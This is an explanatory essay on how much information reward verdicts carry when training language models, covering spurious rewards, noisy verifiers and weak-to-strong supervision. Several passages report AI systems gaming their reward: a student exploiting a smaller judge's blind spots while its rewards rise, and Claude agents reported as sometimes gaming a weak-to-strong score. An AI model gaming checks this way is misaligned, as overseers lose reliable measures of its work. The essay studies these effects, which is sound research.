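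A later experiment avoids this problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the trained model's favourite token only where the two favourites differed, and otherwise let the base model sample at random. They tested this on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition:

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
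| Base model, taking its own favourite at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, taking the trained model's favourite at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement, although the 95% interval runs from 77% to 109%. A few borrowed tokens can have a large effect because the base model continues from each one. Its solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

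The same study tried power sampling, which makes a model's likely outputs more likely without using verdicts. If the base model's most likely solutions were usually correct, this should have worked about as well as training. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, although it also produced more solutions that were repetitive or unfinished within the length limit. This suggests that the verdicts provided information about which of the base model's plausible next steps tend to lead to correct answers, which the model's own confidence did not provide.

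Akgül and colleagues also built a cheaper training method on this idea. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 150 problems and kept 50 problems that had both passes and fails. Then they trained a small add-on to the model, rewarding or penalising its choices only at uncertain tokens. The 3,000 verdicts carry at most 3,000 bits, not counting some extra answers used to choose settings. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning reached 41.0% and 48.5%. The cheaper method cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for those two models.

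Training on the fails also helped. On a smaller Qwen model, training on passes alone raised the MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while using both passes and fails raised it to 50.2%. This fits the information count, since a fail carries about as much information as a pass on problems with a pass rate near 50%.

### Improvement from rewards that carry no information

If the student already has most of what it needs, it might improve even when the verdicts are useless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

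| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which solutions are correct. Yet random rewards achieved almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

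The wrong answers are less puzzling because they can carry some information. The model often gave these answers, and many were close to the correct one, so rewarding them may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other model families, mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues point to the Python code that the Qwen mathematics models often write in their reasoning, even though they can't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions. It got 60.9% of those right and at most 35% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90%.

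Forcing the Qwen model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Because the sentence is the same for every problem, it can't reveal any answers, so the Qwen model must already have had the ability that produced the gain.

It is less clear why random rewards strengthen a useful habit, and researchers have proposed three explanations:

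- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but Shao and colleagues argue that the limit cuts off these pushes unevenly, in favour of what the model already tends to do. Without the limit, their runs improved or got worse by chance.
- **Memorised test problems.** According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates memorised answers.
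- **Model strength.** A stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions that a random reward could reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) favours this explanation over clipping.

Mao and colleagues provide evidence that none of these is a complete explanation. They took versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems that it can't have memorised. An early version learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later version, which had also had some training on more carefully chosen text, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

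The last two versions also responded differently when they trained on identical solutions with identical random rewards. When both trained on solutions written by the later version, for example, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong solutions, so that number can't explain the difference.

These gains are erratic, though. Only four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached high scores, and across twelve later versions the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that same gain of 26.8. Averages are a better measure here than the best run, because choosing the best of eight runs by checking their answers is a form of supervision and can provide up to 3 bits.

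For some models, then, much of the improvement after training on correct verdicts does not come from the information in the verdicts. Comparing this improvement with the gain from random rewards gives a better estimate of the verdicts' contribution, although subtracting one from the other assumes that the two kinds of improvement simply add together.

### One problem and a million verdicts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, checking whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

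One of the problems that worked well is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its samples and 12.8 in 6.3%.

Training used 1,024 solutions per step for well over a thousand steps, so the model received more than a million verdicts. But together these verdicts can't carry more information than the answer key, and an answer with a probability of 6.3% has a surprisal of only 4 bits. The researchers' choice of one problem from 1,209 can add up to another 10 bits. That choice wasn't critical, since most of the other problems they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more.

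So the model can't have learned much mathematics from the answer. The million verdicts strengthened ways of working that also helped on other problems. The model reached nearly 100% on the training problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving long afterwards. The information in the verdicts limits what the student can learn from the supervisor, but the student may need many updates to act on a few bits.

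Changing the answer key shows how little the 4 bits mattered:

| Answer key for the wind problem | MATH-500 score after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8 | 74.8% |
| 12.7 | 73.4% |
| 4 | 57.0% |
| 929725 | 64.4% |

The model almost never answers 929725, so it received no rewards in that run, yet it still improved by 28 points. The training included a term that encourages varied outputs, which raised the score to 63.4% on its own, without any reward. Rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, worked less well than rewarding one it never gave, presumably because training could reinforce the 4.

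Wang and colleagues also found that part of the improvement, whether from training on one problem or on the full set, came from giving answers in the expected format. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the wind problem raised the score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on the full set raised it only to 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology. These results are easier to explain if training on one problem changes general habits that the model already had.

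### Can verdicts reach solutions the base model never samples?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models new reasoning abilities. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of this is

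1 − (1 − p)^k

Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The pattern held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The researchers also read some of the base model's solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with correct reasoning for most of these problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

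By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its base model at every k. The accounting predicts this, because a demonstration can contain steps that the student would almost never write by itself.

"Never samples" should be quantified, however, because a language model normally gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Sampling 256 attempts tests whether a solution lies within roughly 8 bits of selection. A problem that needs 8 bits has a 63% chance of being solved in 256 attempts, one that needs 10 bits has a 22% chance, and one that needs 20 bits has a 0.02% chance. A problem that remains unsolved after 256 attempts could therefore need 12 bits or 12,000.

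Pass@256 may also fall even if training does teach the model something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 8 is already almost certain to be solved in 256 attempts. More training on it can't improve pass@256, but can make the model's solutions less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised the one-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

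Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed then raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number that the base model had solved went unsolved. These new solutions are weaker evidence, since a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved in 256.

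*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training on a small number of samples can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. The loss also seems avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues borrowed the trained model's tokens only where it disagreed with the base model, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, and kept most of the one-attempt improvement. This required running both models at every token, so each attempt took more computation.

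The evidence so far suggests that most of the improvement from ordinary training on verdicts comes from solutions that were already a few bits away. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. This limit applies to each round of selection, but the student changes between rounds, so learning to pass one task may bring solutions to a harder one within reach. Qu cites an experiment in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other, and could use this skill in new settings.

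*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of what the student can solve, gives the student guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. This improved both one-attempt scores and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because some of the information came from the teacher's guidance, the result doesn't show that verdicts alone could have improved the students as much.

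## What a supervisor must know to judge a long output

A proof is valid only if every step is, so a supervisor may have to check hundreds of steps to get a one-bit verdict right. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of steps and makes errors independently. The chance of judging every step of a 200-step proof correctly is then

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

To raise this to 90%, the judge could misjudge only about one step in 1,900.

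If the judge rejects every proof with a step that looks wrong, it will reject 87% of sound proofs, because on average two of the 200 sound steps will look wrong. It will accept only 0.14% of proofs with one real error. If half the proofs are sound, the verdict carries just 0.07 bits of information about whether a proof is sound.

Checking each step twice can largely fix this. If the judge rejects a step only when it looks wrong on two independent readings, 98% of sound proofs pass, and the judge still catches a single real error at least 98% of the time. But the second reading is independent only if the first error was a slip. A judge who rejects a step because they don't know the theorem it relies on will reject it again.

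### Information that a judge cannot use

The text of a proof determines whether it is valid, so a judge who has read it and still cannot tell lacks time, skill or background. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) proposes a measure of information that takes such limits into account. In one of its examples, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent who cannot break the code learns nothing from it.

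Their measure starts from a family V of prediction rules, which contains the rules that a particular observer is able to apply. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprisal about Y that any rule in V can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information.

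Suppose three people read the same pile of proofs, half of which are sound. One skims each proof and cannot judge its validity with better than 50% accuracy, so for this reader the text contains 0 bits of usable information about validity. A specialist reaches 95% confidence on each proof and is right 95% of the time, so 0.71 bits per proof are usable. A reader with unlimited time and skill can use the full bit.

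Reading an output can also make someone's judgment of it less accurate in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when a predictor would have predicted better without the input. If a polished but flawed proof lowers a reader's probability that it is flawed from 50% to 20%, the usable information in that proof is −1.32 bits.

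Under the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a message cannot add information about its source. Processing can still increase the usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. Similarly, writing out the skipped steps of a proof tells a perfect reasoner nothing new, but it may let a less experienced reader check the proof.

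### How much an unreliable verdict carries

Information theory can treat a judge who makes mistakes as a noisy channel, which flips some of the bits that pass through it. If the judge is wrong equally often about good and bad outputs, a verdict can carry at most

capacity = 1 − H(error rate)

bits, where H is the entropy of a two-way choice.

| Error rate | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed for 1 bit |
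|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A verdict reaches this capacity only if half the outputs are good. On a hard task where 1% of the student's outputs are good, a judge with a 10% error rate passes 11 bad outputs for every good one. Its verdict then carries 0.025 bits, compared with 0.081 from a perfect judge.

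A judge who is wrong 90% of the time has the same capacity as one who is wrong 10% of the time, since anyone who knows the error rate can reverse the first judge's verdicts. But ordinary training rewards whatever the judge passes, so what a student learns depends heavily on whether the judge is usually right or usually wrong, which capacity does not measure.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

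Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when a student trains with GRPO on unreliable verdicts. They find that the direction of learning depends on a single number, Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it passes. J is the first rate minus the second, so a perfect judge has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. The judge with a 10% error rate has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 whatever the student's pass rate. Even when 11 out of 12 outputs that pass are bad, a good output is still nine times as likely to pass as a bad one, so training favours the good ones.

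GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation, σ, so the average gap between good and bad outputs becomes J / σ. If b is the probability that the student gives a bad answer to a problem, and it has one way of being right and one way of being wrong, Rad and colleagues derive

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b² (1 − b)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction:

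- If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer.
- If J is zero, the student drifts without improving systematically.
- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

The last factor makes learning slow at pass rates near 0% or 100%, where verdicts also carry little information.

According to this analysis, errors that leave J above zero affect how fast the student learns but not the result it eventually reaches. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect verdicts.

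They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran tests on each solution to find out whether it was correct, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems at the first attempt. The scores after training are averages over five runs:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Score after training |
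|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The verdicts in the last row are nearly random. At the model's starting pass rate, each carries only about 0.003 bits, yet 1,410 training steps on them destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The length limit may have caused some of this loss, because answers that exceeded it automatically received no reward.

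The other rows fit the prediction about direction. They are weaker evidence that errors affect only speed, because training ended after two passes through the data, when the models with unreliable verdicts were still behind. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to their result for the late stage of training, but that result predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. The early stage explains the difference better. For a problem with a pass rate of 12.8%, their equation predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, because rewards are then rare and σ is small. With groups of eight solutions, as in the experiment, the advantage shrinks to roughly 1.25 times, since most groups contain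 no pass.

### Random errors average out

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar experiment with a stronger model and more kinds of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems and scored it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes. The model scored 0.487 before training.

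The student wrote 16 solutions each time a problem came up. In the main experiment, the researchers then chose at random whether to keep or reverse all 48 test results for that group of solutions, and they chose again the next time the problem came up. Reversing a fraction p of the groups gives J = 1 − 2p for each test.

| Groups reversed | J | Runs | Score late in training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
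|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

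The runs differ only in their random seed, and the last interval is so wide because the four runs at 50% had very different results. At low error rates, the intervals also include losses of several points, so the table doesn't show that small errors are harmless.

Much of the tolerance comes from repetition, since each problem came up about 33 times during training. If 30% of the groups are reversed, the chance that most of a problem's 33 groups are reversed is 0.8%. That chance rises to 12% when 40% are reversed, and to one half when 50% are. The scores fall at about the point where a majority vote would start to fail, though training doesn't literally take one.

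Part of the improvement from 0.487 probably has little to do with programming. Early in training, the model often reached its token limit before finishing an answer. The researchers also penalized it whenever it left out a properly marked code block, and they never reversed this penalty. The model could therefore learn to finish and format its answers even when the test results were useless.

The researchers also kept the error rate at 10% and varied which results they reversed together:

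| Results reversed together | Runs | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 4 | 0.884 |
| Every test of all 16 solutions | 6 | 0.883 |
| One test of all 16 solutions | 2 | 0.881 |
| Every test of one solution | 2 | 0.863 |
| Each result separately | 2 | 0.852 |

The differences are tentative because most rows have only two runs, but there is good reason to expect them. Knowing whether a whole group had been reversed would be enough to recover all 48 results, so this kind of error removes at most 0.47 bits of information per group. Separate errors can remove up to 22.5 bits, and they also scramble the comparisons within a group, which are all that GRPO uses. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a student can learn from a judge.

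### Errors that repeat do not average out

If a judge errs independently on 30% of its verdicts, a majority of 11 verdicts is wrong 8% of the time and a majority of 21 is wrong 2.6% of the time. But if the judge has a blind spot, meaning it makes the same mistake about the same output every time, 21 verdicts carry no more information than one. Plesner and colleagues made new random choices throughout training, so their main experiment doesn't cover blind spots.

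A high average J can hide problems on which J is negative. Suppose an answer key is wrong for 10% of problems. The average J is then about 0.9. But on each problem with a wrong key, correct answers always fail and the wrong answer in the key passes, so J is negative if the student ever gives that answer, and more training on the problem makes the student worse at it.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors of this kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first examined the experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which rewarding answers labelled wrong improved a mathematics model by 24 points. They found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had rejected correct answers because of their format.

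After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 12,769 problems whose answers were all wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from about 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, so they were easy for it to repeat. Its average reward was 149% higher with them than with correct answers. A rising reward during training is weak evidence that a model is improving. When the answer key contained random numbers instead, the model ended up below its starting level.

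Errors in real data can be just as persistent. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 problems from BIRD, a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one. Zhu and Kang also tried a method that adjusts rewards for a known error rate, but it brought no consistent improvement. The method assumes that errors are independent, whereas these were tied to particular questions.

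Plesner and colleagues tested a more realistic judge by replacing the tests with a language model that read each solution and predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student reached a final score of 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, half the student's size, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Even with 40% of groups reversed at random, the final score was 0.812. Each judge was used in only one run, but the pattern is what one would expect if the student had learned to make the mistakes that the smaller judge overlooks. Whether a student picks up a supervisor's systematic errors also depends on how easily it can learn them, which the next section covers.

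### Why judging can take less than producing

For some tasks, judging an output clearly takes less knowledge than producing it. Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it to see that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If judging always took as much knowledge as producing, it would be of little use for supervising stronger models.

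In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this idea to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer, then train the student to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method trains the student directly on the same preferences. By the data processing inequality, the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and the student's new outputs can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions, but in practice training with a reward model usually works better.

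One experiment compared training a student model directly on preference data with training it through a reward model built from the same data. The task was summarising text, and both methods used the same starting model and training algorithm. In the reward-model method, the student wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the student trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results. Using the reward model raised the student's win rate by about 10 to 12 points. It also improved a student that had already trained directly on the same preferences.

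Several other explanations fit the results less well. Almost tripling the number of texts made little difference, though it should have helped if the student were simply benefiting from more practice. The reward model still helped when all the preference data came from a narrow set of summaries.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Training the writing model would then only require searching among ways of writing that a simple judge would rate highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model.

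The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and two experiments agree with it:

- **Two-word summaries.** Choosing two words takes almost no planning, so writing is about as simple as judging. The reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
- **A score for matching a reference.** Here the reward counted how many words of a human-written summary appeared in the student's summary in the same order. To judge this, a model needs to know the human-written summary, and then it could just write it out. The reward model brought no improvement.

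The advantage should also disappear with unlimited preference data, because the student could then learn everything directly from the preferences. In terms of usable information, the reward model turns the preferences into a form the student can learn more from, without adding information to them.

These experiments show that learning to judge can take less data than learning to produce. They don't show that a person can judge work well beyond their own ability, because ordinary readers can assess a short summary, and the judge learned from comparisons that people could make. A 200-step proof is easier to check than to find, but a person who lacks the background may be unable to do either.

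### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proofs are the extreme case of judging that is reliable and takes little effort. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step follows fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. Checking requires no mathematical insight, and it doesn't become less reliable as proofs get longer.

AI systems produced several such proofs of famous results in autumn 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives their approximate sizes. OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force has about 230,000 lines. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines. The explanation that came with it is four pages long, according to *The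 Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). A reader who misjudged an average of one line in a million would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of judging all 17 million lines correctly.

The checker determines only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its authors say it means. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a dispute over whether the September proof's formal statement does.

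The best-documented case is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which means that this theory of the forces between elementary particles has a consistent mathematical definition. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof, and on 3 November they were comparing its definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

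The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. If a statement is too weak, the checker accepts a proof of the wrong theorem every time it runs, and training a student on its verdicts would not push the student to prove anything harder.

With formal checking, the supervisor therefore has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, instead of the whole proof. Judging those still took specialists who knew Yang–Mills theory well enough to notice when a definition fell short.

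Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction depends on. To check this, a judge has to know the earlier papers. A judge who has only the proof lacks information in Shannon's sense, because the text doesn't show who had its ideas first and no amount of reasoning about it would reveal that.

A supervisor can judge a proof correctly without understanding why it works. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that continues from where his own paper ended. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. A supervisor without that understanding can still give a student correct verdicts to train on, but is less able to decide what the student should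 work on next.

Without a formal version of a proof, someone has to check every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, about half of them unverified at the time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for mistakes in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. In all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it, the system found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. An expert can often confirm a reported mistake by examining that step, which takes far less work than confirming that a proof has no mistakes. A supervisor with such a system can reject bad proofs with little work but still can't be sure that the remaining ones are correct.

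### Plans and research proposals

A plan or a research proposal has no equivalent of Lean. Nobody has formally stated what makes a research proposal good, and the text of a proposal is usually not enough to judge it. For example, whether a proposed drug trial will succeed depends on facts about the drug that perhaps nobody knows yet, so even a judge with unlimited time to reason would be missing some of the information.

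A supervisor can try to get that information by carrying out the proposal and seeing what happens, but luck makes the outcome an unreliable sign of whether the proposal was good. Suppose good proposals succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. The outcome then has J = 0.2 and carries at most 0.03 bits about whether the proposal was good. It would take at least 34 such outcomes to provide 1 bit, and each might take months or years.

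Expert reviewers can give a verdict much sooner, but measuring their reliability requires a set of proposals whose quality is already known. For work beyond the reviewers' own ability, such a set may not exist. A larger panel would average out independent mistakes, but reviewers who learned the same field from the same textbooks are likely to share some blind spots.

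## When the student corrects a weak supervisor and when it copies the errors

If a weak supervisor consistently misjudges certain cases, collecting more of its labels won't correct those errors. A student that already has the relevant ability may still judge those cases correctly, or it may learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Training rewards both behaviors because it only rewards the student for matching the labels.

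### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues first published their weak-to-strong results in 2023, with GPT-4 as the strongest student and supervisors as weak as GPT-2. In nearly every setting, a student that simply trained on the weak labels outperformed its supervisor. The share of the performance gap that it recovered depended on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered by simple fine-tuning |
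|---|---|
| Language classification | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs |
| Predicting human preferences between replies | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The *confidence loss*, a change to the training objective, rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, but made results slightly worse for smaller students.

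The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. The fall can't have come from memorising repeated examples, so the student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors.

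Stopping training at the best moment raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Choosing the moment by agreement with the weak labels raised recovery by only about 5 points. Perfect timing helped less with the confidence loss, which suggests that the loss had already prevented much of the copying.

These scores are no longer the best. In 2026, two researchers at Anthropic spent a week refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days by repeatedly trying to raise this score, though Anthropic reports that they sometimes gamed it in unexpected ways. Computing the score requires the right answers, so a supervisor without them could not run the same search, although a method found this way might transfer to other tasks.

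### Why classification suits a pretrained student

Every label in a film-review dataset answers the same question, so thousands of labels are evidence about one rule. If the student already represents that rule, it needs very little information to start using it.

Burns and colleagues found signs that their student models could already do the tasks before fine-tuning. On many of the seven language tasks they tested, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning, even though five yes-or-no labels carry at most 5 bits.

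They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing the model. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78%, so training on these flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations.

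The models may have seen similar questions during pretraining, which would make their ability to answer them unusually easy to elicit. To check this, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label photographs for stronger vision models that had learned only from unlabelled images. These students still recovered roughly 40–60% of the gap, so the effect doesn't require earlier exposure to the labels.

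### Two rules that explain the same labels

A simplified calculation shows why copying becomes more attractive as the number of labels grows. It is an illustration, and real training follows it only loosely. Suppose the supervisor labels n examples and gets a fraction e of them wrong. The student considers two rules:

- report the truth;
- report what the supervisor would say.

The student chooses the rule with the shorter total description, counted as the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. If a rule's length is minus the logarithm of its prior probability, this is the same as choosing the rule that is more probable given the labels.

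The truth rule doesn't predict which labels are wrong, so it pays H(e) bits per label for the supervisor's mistakes. If those mistakes are fully predictable, the copying rule pays nothing per label. But it may take longer to describe, because it has to include the supervisor's misconceptions. The totals are:

truth: L(truth) + n × H(e)

copying: L(copying)

Copying therefore wins when

n > (L(copying) − L(truth)) / H(e)

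With a 10% error rate, H(e) is 0.469 bits, so 1,000 labels favour copying over the truth by 469 bits, or about 4.7 bits for each of the roughly 100 mistakes. The student will choose the truth only if its prior favours the truth by more than 469 bits, which means considering it at least 10^141 times as probable as copying.

That is less extreme than it sounds, since a rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe starts out 2^1000 times less probable. The table gives the number of labels after which copying wins:

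| Supervisor's error rate | Copying rule is 1,000 bits longer | Copying rule is 10,000 bits longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,377 | 123,773 |
| 5% | 3,492 | 34,917 |
| 10% | 2,132 | 21,322 |
| 20% | 1,385 | 13,852 |

A more accurate supervisor delays the student's switch to copying errors but doesn't prevent it. If the copying rule is at least as short as the truth rule, the student copies the errors from the start.

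When the supervisor's mistakes are purely random, the copying rule can't predict them either, so it also needs H(e) bits per label to encode them. It saves nothing on each label, so more labels never make up for the extra bits needed to describe the longer rule.

Most supervisors make both systematic and random mistakes. Suppose one mislabels all very long reviews, which make up 5% of the total, and makes enough random mistakes on the others to bring its overall error rate to 10%. Encoding the labels with the rule "report the truth, except on very long reviews" saves 0.186 bits per label compared with the rule "always report the truth". If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, including it gives a shorter total description after 108 labels.

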